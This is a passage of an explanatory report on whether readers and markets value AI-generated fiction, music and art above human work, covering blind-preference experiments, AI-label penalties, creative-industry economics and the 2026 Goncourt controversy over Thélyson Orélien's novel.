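# What happens when people judge AI creative work more valuable than human work: markets, creators and the worth of human authorship

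## What does it mean for machine work to be more valuable, and what is unusual about creative goods?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request, after training on very large collections of existing work. People now buy novels and songs made with it, often without knowing, and in some experiments that hide who made each work, participants prefer the machine's work to a person's. If that preference lasts and spreads, it could affect who can earn a living by writing or composing, which works find an audience, and whether buyers keep paying extra for human-made work. Much depends on what people mean by "valuable", a word they use for at least three different measurements.

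### Three senses of "more valuable"

Blind preference is which work people choose or rate higher when nobody tells them who made it. Informed preference is which they choose or rate higher when they know, or think they know, who made it. Market value is what the work earns.

Suppose a hypothetical publisher has two crime novels, one by a person and one by a machine, and asks readers to score them out of ten. When the manuscripts have no names on them, the machine's novel averages 7 and the human's 6. A second group reads the same novels with truthful labels, and the machine's averages 5.5 and the human's 6.5. The publisher then sells both under ordinary-looking author names without mentioning AI. The machine's novel, priced at $3, sells 30,000 copies and brings in $90,000. The human's, priced at $12, sells 5,000 copies and brings in $60,000.

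The machine's novel won on blind scores, lost on labelled scores and won on sales, and all three results are valid because they measure different things. The blind scores measure how readers respond to the words. The labelled scores also reflect what readers believe about where the words came from. The fall from 7 to 5.5 is the label penalty, the drop caused by the AI label alone. Sales also depend on the price, the cover, the shop's recommendations and, in this case, buyers' false belief that a person wrote the book. Some buyers cared who wrote it and would not have bought it had they known.

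Sales figures also leave out the value readers get beyond the price they pay. A reader who would have paid $10 for the $3 novel gets $7 of this value, which economists call consumer surplus. A cheap book can therefore do its readers more good than an expensive one while earning less.

A French literary dispute in autumn 2026 was close to a public test of this, though not a clean one. It concerned *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. Chauvin (2026), in *Rentrée littéraire 2026*, reported that the novel had already won the Prix du Roman Fnac and a place on the list for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, when suspicions of AI writing arose. Orélien firmly denied them. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), an anonymous account on X made the accusation first, and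 an analysis by the AI-text detector Pangram then supported it. Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the method is statistical and leaves some uncertainty. The Goncourt Academy removed the book from its list of sixteen, judging that it was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI.

But the novel's sales peaked after the accusations, and it sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). By mid-October sales were slowing, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. In November the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

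The Academy reversed its verdict on the same pages once it changed its mind about who had written them, while sales rose. The jurors presumably thought they were reading a man's own work the first time, so that verdict was also an informed preference rather than a blind one. AI was not the only charge, since RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) recorded that the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, also cited revelations of plagiarism. And a scandal sells books whatever it is about, so the peak in sales is weak evidence that buyers don't care about authorship.

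### How creative goods differ from other goods

The thousandth chair costs nearly as much to make as the first, but once an author has spent perhaps two years writing a novel, each extra e-book costs almost nothing. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) starts its account of copyright from this difference. If anyone may sell copies, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of copying, so authors can't recover the cost of the first copy and fewer people write. Copyright keeps the price up by giving the author a monopoly, but the higher price excludes some readers. Someone who would pay $2 for an e-book, but not $12, goes without it even though sending them the file would cost nothing.

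Producers also have to pay for that first copy before anyone knows whether it will sell. The economist Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, called this property "nobody knows", after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that nobody in Hollywood knows anything. No one can be sure what buyers will pay until they see the finished work, and by then the producer can't recover the costs. Studios and publishers still spend heavily on forecasting, because even a small improvement in telling hits from flops is worth a lot when each flop is a total loss.

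Caves distinguished two ways creative work varies. Some differences are matters of taste, as when one reader wants a slow ghost story and another wants a fast one. Others are differences of rank, where nearly everyone in the trade agrees that one cinematographer or singer is better than another. The distinction matters when interpreting any blind test. If 60 percent of readers prefer the machine's novel, 40 percent still prefer the human's, and both may sell if the market has room for them. An average score doesn't show this split, or whether the 40 percent would pay enough to keep the human author writing.

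Caves also observed that artists like the work for its own sake and will do it for less than they could earn elsewhere. Would-be artists therefore seem to be in permanent oversupply, and galleries, labels and publishers turn most of them away. Creative labour markets were crowded and badly paid at the bottom long before AI could produce creative work.

"Nobody knows" also applies to buyers. A person can inspect a chair in the shop, but has to read a novel to find out whether it is good, and by then has paid for it. Buyers therefore rely on a sample chapter, a prize, a friend's advice or an author they have liked before. An author's name helps them predict what the text will be like, and it may also matter in itself, because they want something a person made. A label penalty could therefore come from low expectations of the text or from caring about who made it. In the first case, it should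 shrink as buyers find out that the machine's books are good, but in the second, better prose won't remove it.

The last unusual feature of creative work is how unevenly it pays. Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981) explains why, and the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars* gives his argument in plain language. The argument depends on two conditions. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since three dull concerts don't add up to one good one. Second, technology lets one performer serve an enormous audience with about the same effort as a small one. When singers could only perform live, the best one filled a single hall each night, and the second-best got everyone who couldn't find a seat. Recordings remove that limit. If both singers' records sell at the same price and most listeners think the first singer is slightly better, most of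 them buy hers, and a small difference in talent becomes a huge difference in income.

Listening on streaming services is concentrated in a small share of tracks. Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counted 253 million tracks on audio services worldwide, and 88 percent of them had 1,000 streams or fewer in the year. The 541,000 tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams were about a fifth of one percent of the catalogue, but they drew 49.4 percent of all listening. Only 29 tracks passed a billion streams. Even if every track in the bottom group had reached 1,000 streams, together they would have made up only about 4.4 percent of the year's 5.1 trillion streams.

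Economists disagree about whether talent explains why a few artists become stars. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) contrasts Rosen's explanation, which rests on talent, with his own. Adler argues that people enjoy music or books more when they know something about them and can discuss them with others, so they benefit from choosing what everyone else has chosen. Stars can then emerge from a crowd of equally gifted artists, largely by luck. If a machine wrote slightly better than people do, that edge could win it most of the market under Rosen's theory, but under Adler's it would matter little until people started talking about the machine's book, which is a separate problem because attention is limited.

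### What generative AI changes

AI makes the first copy of a creative work cheaper to produce, whereas further copies were already nearly free. Earlier technology had started to lower the cost of the first copy. De Rassenfosse and colleagues recount that bringing an album to market used to cost roughly a million dollars, until inexpensive recording software and online distribution let musicians do it with very little investment. But somebody still had to write and sing the song, which generative AI can now do.

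Their 2024 paper distinguished creating a work from developing it, as in writing a film script and then shooting the film, and judged that AI had so far reduced the cost of development much less. Development has since become cheaper. Google's video model Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 per second of footage at 720p resolution, 30 percent less than its predecessor, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). At that rate, the raw footage for a ninety-minute film costs $378. A real production would cost many times more, because it would discard most of its takes and pay people to choose and edit the rest, but the total would still be far less than the cost of a crew and a set.

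De Rassenfosse and colleagues use the "nobody knows" property to explain why cheaper first copies matter to people other than producers. If a novel costs $10,000 to produce and publishers can foresee exactly what each one will be worth to readers, they publish every novel worth more than $10,000. If the cost then falls to $1,000, they add only novels worth between $1,000 and $10,000, which is a modest gain.

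Now suppose publishers can't predict which books will succeed. They have a hundred manuscripts, of which ninety-nine will turn out to be worth $1,000 each and one $200,000, so the average manuscript is worth about $3,000. If each book cost $10,000 to produce, publishers would produce none of them. At $1,000 each, all hundred cost $100,000 and yield $299,000. The ninety-nine ordinary books are worth only what they cost, so the entire gain of $199,000 comes from the one hit, which would otherwise not exist. Most of the gain from cheap creation comes from such unexpected hits.

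The argument holds only if some of the cheap works turn out to be very good. De Rassenfosse and colleagues thought machines left to run by themselves might make works of "predictably modest quality", which would have little chance of drawing audiences away from human ones. This has proved wrong as a general expectation.

According to Entangled Text, the romance novelist Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, or about one every two days, and she advises other authors not to disclose that they use AI. She has a commercial reason for working so fast. In a Guardian interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), she describes a Kindle algorithm that favours authors who publish at least monthly. Her output shows that AI can produce saleable genre fiction in bulk, but it is weaker evidence of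 how good any one of the books is.

Xania Monet, an AI-generated singer, reached the top 30 of Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart in 2025, becoming the first AI act to appear on any Billboard radio chart. Luminate mentions a reported $3 million advance. A picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney had already won the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. In late 2026, people use image models for harder tasks, such as keeping a character recognisable through a long film.

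Video has moved fastest. Built-in sound is now expected as standard, and clips commonly run 15 to 30 seconds (gen-ai.news, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, 2026). Google's model lets users revise a clip by conversation (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). The video company Higgsfield advertises single generations of more than ten minutes, up from one minute (gen-ai.news, *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10*, 2026). The usual video rankings come from blind votes that compare one model's clip with another's, so they don't show whether anyone would prefer a model's clip to a film crew's.

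### Generated and assisted work

A work is fully generated when a person only makes a request and perhaps picks among the results. In AI-assisted work, a person makes the thing and hands parts of the job to software. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a study that Netflix helped fund, includes examples of assistance. Animators at K&K Design in Nagoya draw the key frames and let AI fill in the ones between, which cuts a week's work to a few hours. Film editors use synthetic voices to try out scenes before the set designers start. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, 22 percent of British writers said they used generative AI.

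The difference between generating a novel and assisting its author matters economically because a generated novel takes some of its sales from human ones, whereas an assistant can increase a human author's output. In practice, generated and AI-assisted novels are hard to tell apart. *C'était ça ou mourir* could be either or, if its author is right, neither.

One study used Pangram's detector to classify 14,419 self-published novels and other fiction e-books by how much of their text looked machine-written. It classed a book as "substantial AI" if the share was more than 25 percent and "light AI" if it was less. *AI knjige čine 33% novih bestseler naslova u 2026* (2026), a Serbian news item summarizing the study, reports that about 20 percent of the books were "substantial AI". The rule is clear and repeatable, but it measures only the wording, and much of what people mean by authorship is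 in other parts of the work, such as the plot and characters. A writer who plans every scene and has software phrase them would be classed as "substantial AI", while someone who gets the plot and characters from a chatbot and then writes the book in their own words may not be detected at all.

### Creative and informational goods

News, reference works and advice, like novels and songs, are expensive to produce and nearly free to copy. But people want a song for the experience of hearing it, and they want a train timetable or a medical explanation for what it lets them know or do. Variety is worth much less in information than in stories or songs, because a reader needs only one correct departure time.

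Informational goods are also easier than creative goods to replace without copying. Copyright protects an author's wording but not the underlying ideas, so a chatbot can restate a newspaper's findings, and readers of the restatement may never open the article. A summary of a novel, however, does not replace reading it. In 2024, de Rassenfosse and colleagues wrote that a chatbot can give a searcher an organised answer that once took a search engine, an analyst and a writer, but can also divert readers from the newspapers whose reporting it draws on.

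Blind preference is also weaker evidence of quality for this kind of good. Most readers may prefer a machine's account of a drug's side effects because it is clear and confident, but the account may still be wrong. By contrast, if most readers enjoy a machine's ghost story more, it is the better ghost story for those readers.

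## Do people already prefer machine work when they do not know who made it?

Readers who don't know who wrote a short piece of prose often prefer the AI's work, though usually by a modest margin. The result depends on who is reading, what text the model learned from and which human work it is compared with. The most detailed evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), in which trained writers and AI models imitated the same well-known authors. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could compete with the people whose books it had learned from, which matters in copyright lawsuits.

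### Fifty authors, imitated by people and machines

The researchers picked 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers from leading American postgraduate writing programmes (MFAs) and paid them $75 for each imitation of up to 450 words, with no deadline. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen, based on a passage the author had written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. These models date from 2024, and people in late 2026 use much stronger ones.

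For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy of the model further on each author's work. They bought each author's complete works as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They left out the passages that the contestants had to recreate, and checked that the output did not repeat the author's sentences.

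The judges were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. They compared two unsigned passages, one by a human and one by a machine, and chose the one that was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that imitated it more closely. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of a choice are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 70 percent of readers pick the AI passage, the odds for AI are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds for the human are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 5.4. A ratio of 1 is a tie, and a ratio below 1 means more readers chose the human passage. A ratio of 5.42 therefore means that about seven readers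 in ten chose the AI passage, not that more than five chose it for every one who chose the human passage.

The table gives each odds ratio, followed by the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The shares for prompted AI were converted from the odds ratios.

| Readers and question | AI with prompting alone | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
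| General readers: better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

With prompting alone, the experts chose the human passage nearly three times in four, while general readers tended to prefer the machine passage on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine passage on both questions.

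The experts' majority on quality is slim, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 percent. It rests on 270 judgments of only 30 machine passages, because each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with three human passages. The general readers' preference is firmer. With both groups of readers pooled, the machine won most of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so the preference did not come from a few authors who are easy to imitate.

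General readers, however, hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning that people agree no more often than chance and 1 that they always agree. On writing quality, general readers scored 0.08 with prompted AI and 0.12 with fine-tuned AI, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers looking at the same pair picked the same passage roughly 55 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent by chance.

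The small average preference is unlikely to be luck, because it persisted over thousands of judgments. But in Caves's terms, the general readers were mostly expressing taste, while the experts were closer to ranking the passages by quality. The experts had also been through similar programmes and may have learned the same idea of good prose there. Rosen's theory of superstars requires most buyers to agree on who is slightly better, and the general readers did not agree on which passages were better.

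Fine-tuning also removed most of the traces that detectors use. Pangram, the detector involved in the Goncourt affair, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, but general readers did so much less. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between detection and the experts' dislike. Three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter, so the experts were mostly reacting to something the researchers had not measured.

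Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The MFA writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 covers only raw text in short pieces, and a person would still have to plan the novel and join and edit the pieces. Even if that work cost $5,000, the total would be about a fifth of the writer's fee.

The human contestants were also at a disadvantage. They were writing to order in someone else's voice, and the study gave them only 20 samples, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. The experiment therefore shows that readers prefer a machine's imitation of Atwood to a talented young writer's, but not that they prefer either imitation to Atwood's own writing.

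### Famous passages and complete stories

The New York Times came closer to testing that with an online quiz in March 2026. The newspaper gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages by famous writers and asked it to write its own version of each in its own voice. More than 86,000 readers compared the versions with the originals, and 54 percent preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz in support of their own findings.

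The forum post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists results for the five pairs, and they differ widely. Cormac McCarthy tied with the machine. Ursula Le Guin got 51 percent, Elizabeth Bishop 52 and Hilary Mantel 56. Only the science writer Carl Sagan lost, by 35 to 65. These figures average 51 percent for AI rather than the overall 54, perhaps because the two counts date from different days. Without Sagan, the human writers lead with 52 percent, so the machine's overall lead depends on one paragraph of popular science.

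A near tie with McCarthy and Le Guin is still a striking result for a machine, but the quiz format helped the machine. The McCarthy paragraph is a speech about war by the judge in *Blood Meridian*, and it gains much of its menace from what the reader has already seen him do. Quiz-takers saw only a few unattributed sentences. They had also chosen to take a quiz about AI writing, so they may not resemble book buyers.

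The forum poster preferred the human passage every time and was baffled that others did not. The poster argued that each sentence in Mantel's paragraph on secrecy gives a reason for the one before, whereas Claude's sentences follow one another without that connection. A commenter who also read closely disagreed, finding three layers of meaning in Claude's paragraph about letters that can be read in several ways.

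Farrell (2026) used complete stories instead of extracts in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* In January 2025 he gave 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, a small town in northern Italy, three stories of between 1,300 and 1,800 words. One was "L'incosciente" by Alberto Moravia, from his *Roman Tales* of 1954. ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two, imitating the plot and style of Moravia's story. Farrell left out two volunteers who had not rated all three.

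Moravia's story averaged 6.83 out of 10, and the machine's stories averaged 7.33 and 7.42. With 18 readers whose scores typically varied by about two points, a gap of about half a point could easily be chance. The machine's stories also took 16 of the 22 first places (Farrell allowed ties), but chance would have given them about 15, because two of the three stories were the machine's. The test is better evidence that ordinary readers did not mind the machine's stories than that they preferred them. Professional translators had noticed grammatical errors and traces of English in the same two stories, but none of the library readers mentioned any. The machine's stories reminded some readers of Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino, and Moravia's reminded one of a contemporary English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby.

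The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a test in which he and three other established professionals wrote short stories on one subject, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reported in its headline that three in four readers preferred AI. Eight stories and a newsletter's headline are thin evidence, but the professionals were writing as themselves, not imitating anyone. Some other tests that seem to favour AI stories, such as the one in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), were not blind, because the researchers told every reader, truly or falsely, whether a person or AI had written the story.

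### Liking music and being moved by it

*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a September 2024 experiment in which 152 people compared two pairs of one-minute instrumental tracks, one pair calm and the other upbeat. In each pair, the music generator Suno made one track, and a producer at the wellness-music company Myndstream composed the other from the same brief. Listeners said which track they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood. Only 51 of them heard the tracks without labels, so only their answers measure blind preference.

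Of those 51 listeners, 69 percent preferred the AI's calm track, but only 51 percent thought it conveyed calm better. With the upbeat pair, 39 percent preferred the AI track and 12 percent thought it conveyed the mood better. Of the 20 listeners who preferred the AI's upbeat track, 13 said the human one was more effective.

People use music to fall asleep, exercise or get through a working day, and for those purposes answers to the second question may predict what they will keep playing better than answers to the first. But the study used only one pair of tracks per mood, so it provides little evidence about AI music as a whole. A different Suno track made from the same upbeat brief might have won. Ray Chaudhuri also worked for Myndstream, which supplied the human tracks, although Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently.

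The two researchers cite an earlier test, by Zenieris in 2023, in which listeners who did not know the music's origin preferred AI in two cases out of three. Suno's calm track is therefore not the only AI music that listeners have preferred in a blind test.

### Blind readers still guess

People still wonder who made a work when the maker's name is hidden. Listeners who heard the tracks without labels were also asked which one they thought a person had composed, and only 14 percent got it right for the calm pair. Of the 34 listeners in this comparison who preferred the AI's calm track, 32 thought a person had composed it.

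In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the newsletter writer Max Read argues that people in most side-by-side tests want to prefer human work, so they decide from the style which passage is human and then prefer that one. His main example is a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, who asked people to tell AI poems from poems by well-known poets. The participants were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. That suggests they could tell the two styles apart to some extent but mislabeled them, taking the simple poems for human and the difficult ones for garbled machine output. Read reports that a 2024 image quiz by the blogger Scott Alexander had results much like those of the newspaper quiz.

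If he is right, the preference for AI writing in blind comparisons is unstable. Readers who learn what machine prose sounds like will avoid it, and may come to like clumsy or difficult sentences because they take them as signs of a human author. Model makers can respond by changing the style, as the fine-tuned imitations of Atwood and others show.

The music results fit this account, but they would look the same if listeners enjoyed a track first and then concluded that a person had made it. A test that never mentions AI can help separate the two explanations, because readers have less reason to guess who wrote what they are reading. Farrell told his volunteers nothing about AI beforehand, and only one of them raised it in her comments. His machine stories still did at least as well as Moravia's. Mistaking machine work for human work is therefore probably not the only reason people like it,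 though a sample of 18 is too small to show how much the mistake contributes.

### Easy reading and literary merit

Readers may prefer machine writing simply because it takes less effort to read. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) tested this with ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. The 101 readers, who did not know where the stories came from, enjoyed the machine's story more in 67 percent of comparisons.

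Each reader also chose one of four definitions of kitsch and then said which story was kitschier. Readers who took kitsch to mean sentimental or emotionally manipulative writing chose the machine's story 85 percent of the time. Those who took it to mean writing that is very easy to read chose the machine's story 71 percent of the time. This second group enjoyed the machine's story more than the human one 80 percent of the time when they had judged it kitschier, and 52 percent of the time when they had not. Readers who defined kitsch as bad art mostly applied the word to the human stories, and they enjoyed the machine's stories more.

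One of the machine's stories shows what these readers were responding to, because it explains a father's feelings and offers some comfort at the end. His drinking led to his small daughter's death, and he sits in the dark with her stuffed lion and a nearly empty bottle. By the last lines he has resolved to change. In the competition-winning story that the machine's story was based on, a man drinks on a park bench for hours and has nothing and no one to go back to.

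Klinge and colleagues trace the difference to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies show people several answers to the same request, ask which is best, and adjust the model towards the kind they choose. Max Read points out that a blind preference test closely resembles this exercise, which gives the machine an advantage few human writers have. A novelist may want to unsettle readers, but people choosing quickly between two passages penalise that.

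But whether this counts against the machine depends on what the test is for. A literary prize jury can reasonably reject a story that readers enjoy more, because it is looking for something else, but a publisher of commercial romance probably can't, because it depends on sales. A test meant to predict sales should include easy enjoyment, provided that readers don't tire of it after the tenth such book, which a test of a single sitting can't show.

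Klinge and colleagues go further and argue that any attempt to remove people from the creative process will lead to kitsch. Their experiment used one model, with a short prompt and no fine-tuning, so it can't support a claim that broad. The fine-tuned models in the Atwood experiment had also learned from human text, yet trained writers preferred their passages by a small majority. However, the detailed plan for each passage came from a published author.

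### Longer texts and newer models

In *a simple question about ai and art*, the writer Ben Mauk asks why nearly every attempt to prove that AI can make literature relies on short excerpts and on models trained to imitate particular professionals. One reason for using short excerpts is that people can read two paragraphs in a minute, while two novels would take them days. Another is that the models of 2024 could not keep a long story coherent. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers behind the Atwood experiment says that voice shows up quickly, but that sustaining plot, character and pace over tens of thousands of words is harder. He expects the realistic approach will be for a writer to steer the model scene by scene.

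Some evidence suggests that short passages hide what sets machine fiction apart. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human stories with more than 51,000 AI-written ones and reports that the two can still be told apart by their narrative choices when surface style is removed. Fine-tuning a model on an author's sentences may not change those choices, and readers have little chance to notice them in 450 words.

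Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested longer texts with newer models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translate the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels into English, with rounds of automatic review and revision. Fifteen avid readers, two per book, read about 8,000 words of each version and compared the AI translations with the published human ones.

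Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of the 30 comparisons, or 63 percent, but 30 comparisons are too few to rule out a tie. A day later, the same readers compared the texts again in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, or 68 percent, a statistically significant majority. The human advantage was similar whether people read 30 pages or one paragraph. The quality of the machine translation also varied more within a single book, and one reader called it "translation for dummies". Still, in just over half of their responses, readers said they would be fairly or very willing to continue with the machine version, compared with two thirds for the human one.

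These results conflict with the main study's, even though the models are about two years newer. The human work was also different, since the published translations were finished professional work and the MFA passages were exercises. A translation also has to stay faithful to someone else's book, which limits how much a model can change the text to make it easier to read. Readers could not reliably tell which version was which, so any preference for human work in this test did not come simply from recognizing who made it. They did tend to prefer the version they believed was human, as one would expect from Max Read's argument.

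Translation doesn't test whether a model can invent a plot, and most of these experiments gave the machine something a person had already invented. The imitators of Atwood worked from a summary of a real passage, Claude rewrote famous paragraphs for the newspaper, the flash fiction came from prize-winning premises, and the Italian stories borrowed Moravia's plot. The tests mainly measure how well a machine carries out an idea, and much less whether it can come up with a good one.

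Writing a whole book is harder than writing an excerpt. *AutoFiction*, a research platform, hosts 41 AI-generated books in various genres and records readers' reviews, their comments on chapters and paragraphs, and how long they spend reading. The first readers found interesting ideas and descriptions but also had reservations. Reading time could show where people lose interest in a long book, which a choice between two excerpts cannot.

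Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, studied the effect of having a person do part of the work. They took the first halves of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and asked 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds to rank four endings for each, without knowing how each ending was made. The original author wrote one ending, ChatGPT-4 wrote a second from the opening alone and a third with detailed instructions, and the original author made the fourth by editing ChatGPT's text.

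Readers ranked the edited endings highest for quality, followed by the authors' own, then the two unedited machine versions, with the least guided one last. Only the difference between the edited endings and the least guided ones was statistically significant, so the test does not show that using AI produced better endings than the authors could write alone. Readers also rated the edited endings lowest for originality. They found them polished and easy to follow, but with less of the individual style they looked for in literary fiction.

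## What happens to that preference when people know the maker?

Telling readers that AI wrote a text lowers their opinion of it, usually by a few percent, even when a person actually wrote it. Whether this is enough to make them prefer human work depends on how strongly they preferred the AI work when they didn't know who made it. It is less clear whether readers who rate a story lower because of the label also spend less time or money on it.

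### Changing the maker and the label separately

If readers see truthful labels and prefer the human's story, they may be responding to the story or to the label. Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, separated the two by giving some readers false labels. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human writers and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that AI had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

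Il Foglio reports that readers rated the machine's stories 6 percent higher than the human ones on quality and 8 percent higher on engagement, and that ratings rose a further 3 percent when readers believed a person was the author. Machine stories that readers believed were human therefore received the highest ratings.

The table shows roughly what this means for the quality scores, assuming that the label matters equally for human and AI stories. A human-written story labeled as AI is set at 100.

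| | Readers think a person wrote it | Readers think AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Human story | 103 | 100 |
| AI story | 109 | 106 |

With truthful labels, the human stories score 103 and the machine's score 106. The label penalty halves the machine's lead but doesn't reverse it, unlike in the example of the two crime novels, where the machine's book lost first place because of its label.

The study's weak point is that it used only six stories. A large group of readers can measure the appeal of those six precisely, but three different human stories might have done better. Two other studies found that human stories drew readers in more, which was one of the same measures. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Chu and Liu, which also swapped the labels and found that readers were more absorbed in the human stories. Appel,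 Malecki and colleagues compared 100 stories by students with 100 by ChatGPT. Their 380 readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less drawn into ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to its sparing use of personal pronouns. Readers' preference between human and AI stories therefore varies from study to study, but the AI label lowered ratings in both experiments that swapped labels.

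Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments in which 905 people read a human story and a machine story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40 percent of the time in one experiment and 52 percent in the other. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so in the first experiment many readers probably mistook the machine's style for a person's, as in the poetry test that Max Read describes. People who reported expertise with AI did better than others, but people who reported expertise in fiction did not.

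In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says people underestimate what AI can do because they assume that creative writing takes emotional understanding and lived experience.

### Sixteen experiments on the penalty

In the most thorough attempt to find out when the penalty appears, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers in each comparison saw the same text, nearly always written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that AI had written it and others that a person had, usually a participant in an earlier study. The AI label lowered evaluations by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

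The researchers then tried to shrink the penalty. They compared poems with prose, first-person with third-person narration, and sad texts with happy ones. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence. They also had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities before the story. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty. Raj called the result "really sticky" in an interview for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

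A few changes seemed to affect the penalty at first. In one experiment it was smaller for a story about aliens, as if readers minded a machine author less when there were no people in the story. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,500 readers and the difference disappeared. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in the next three. Sixteen experiments will produce some flukes, but the researchers repeated the experiments that gave surprising results, which makes their conclusion more credible than that of any single study.

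The last three experiments tested collaboration. In the largest, 1,572 people read one of five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition. The researchers told a third of them that a person had written the story, a third that AI had, and a third that a person had written it using AI. The AI label lowered the story's appeal score by 0.393, and the collaboration label lowered it by almost the same amount, 0.390.

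That puts writers who admit to using AI for part of their work at a disadvantage. In Asano and Bastos's blind test, the endings that authors made by editing ChatGPT's text ranked highest. A truthful label on such an ending would apparently reduce its appeal as much as if AI had written all of it. On these figures, Coral Hart's advice to other novelists not to disclose their use of AI makes commercial sense.

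The human creator in these comparisons was usually a stranger with no reputation. Readers might lose much more interest if they learned that a favourite novelist's new book was machine-written, but the 6.2 percent average doesn't measure that loss.

### What people say and what they pay

People lose nothing by giving a story a low rating, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, put a price on reading a story's ending to see whether people's choices would match their ratings. They had GPT-4 write a story of under a thousand words in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read a short biography of Brown. Half then read the story believing he had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

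The story broke off just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Readers then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest, and how many minutes of dull copying work they would do for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the ending and paid the drawn price rather than their own bid. People had no reason to understate what the ending was worth to them, because a lower bid would not reduce the price and could lose them the ending.

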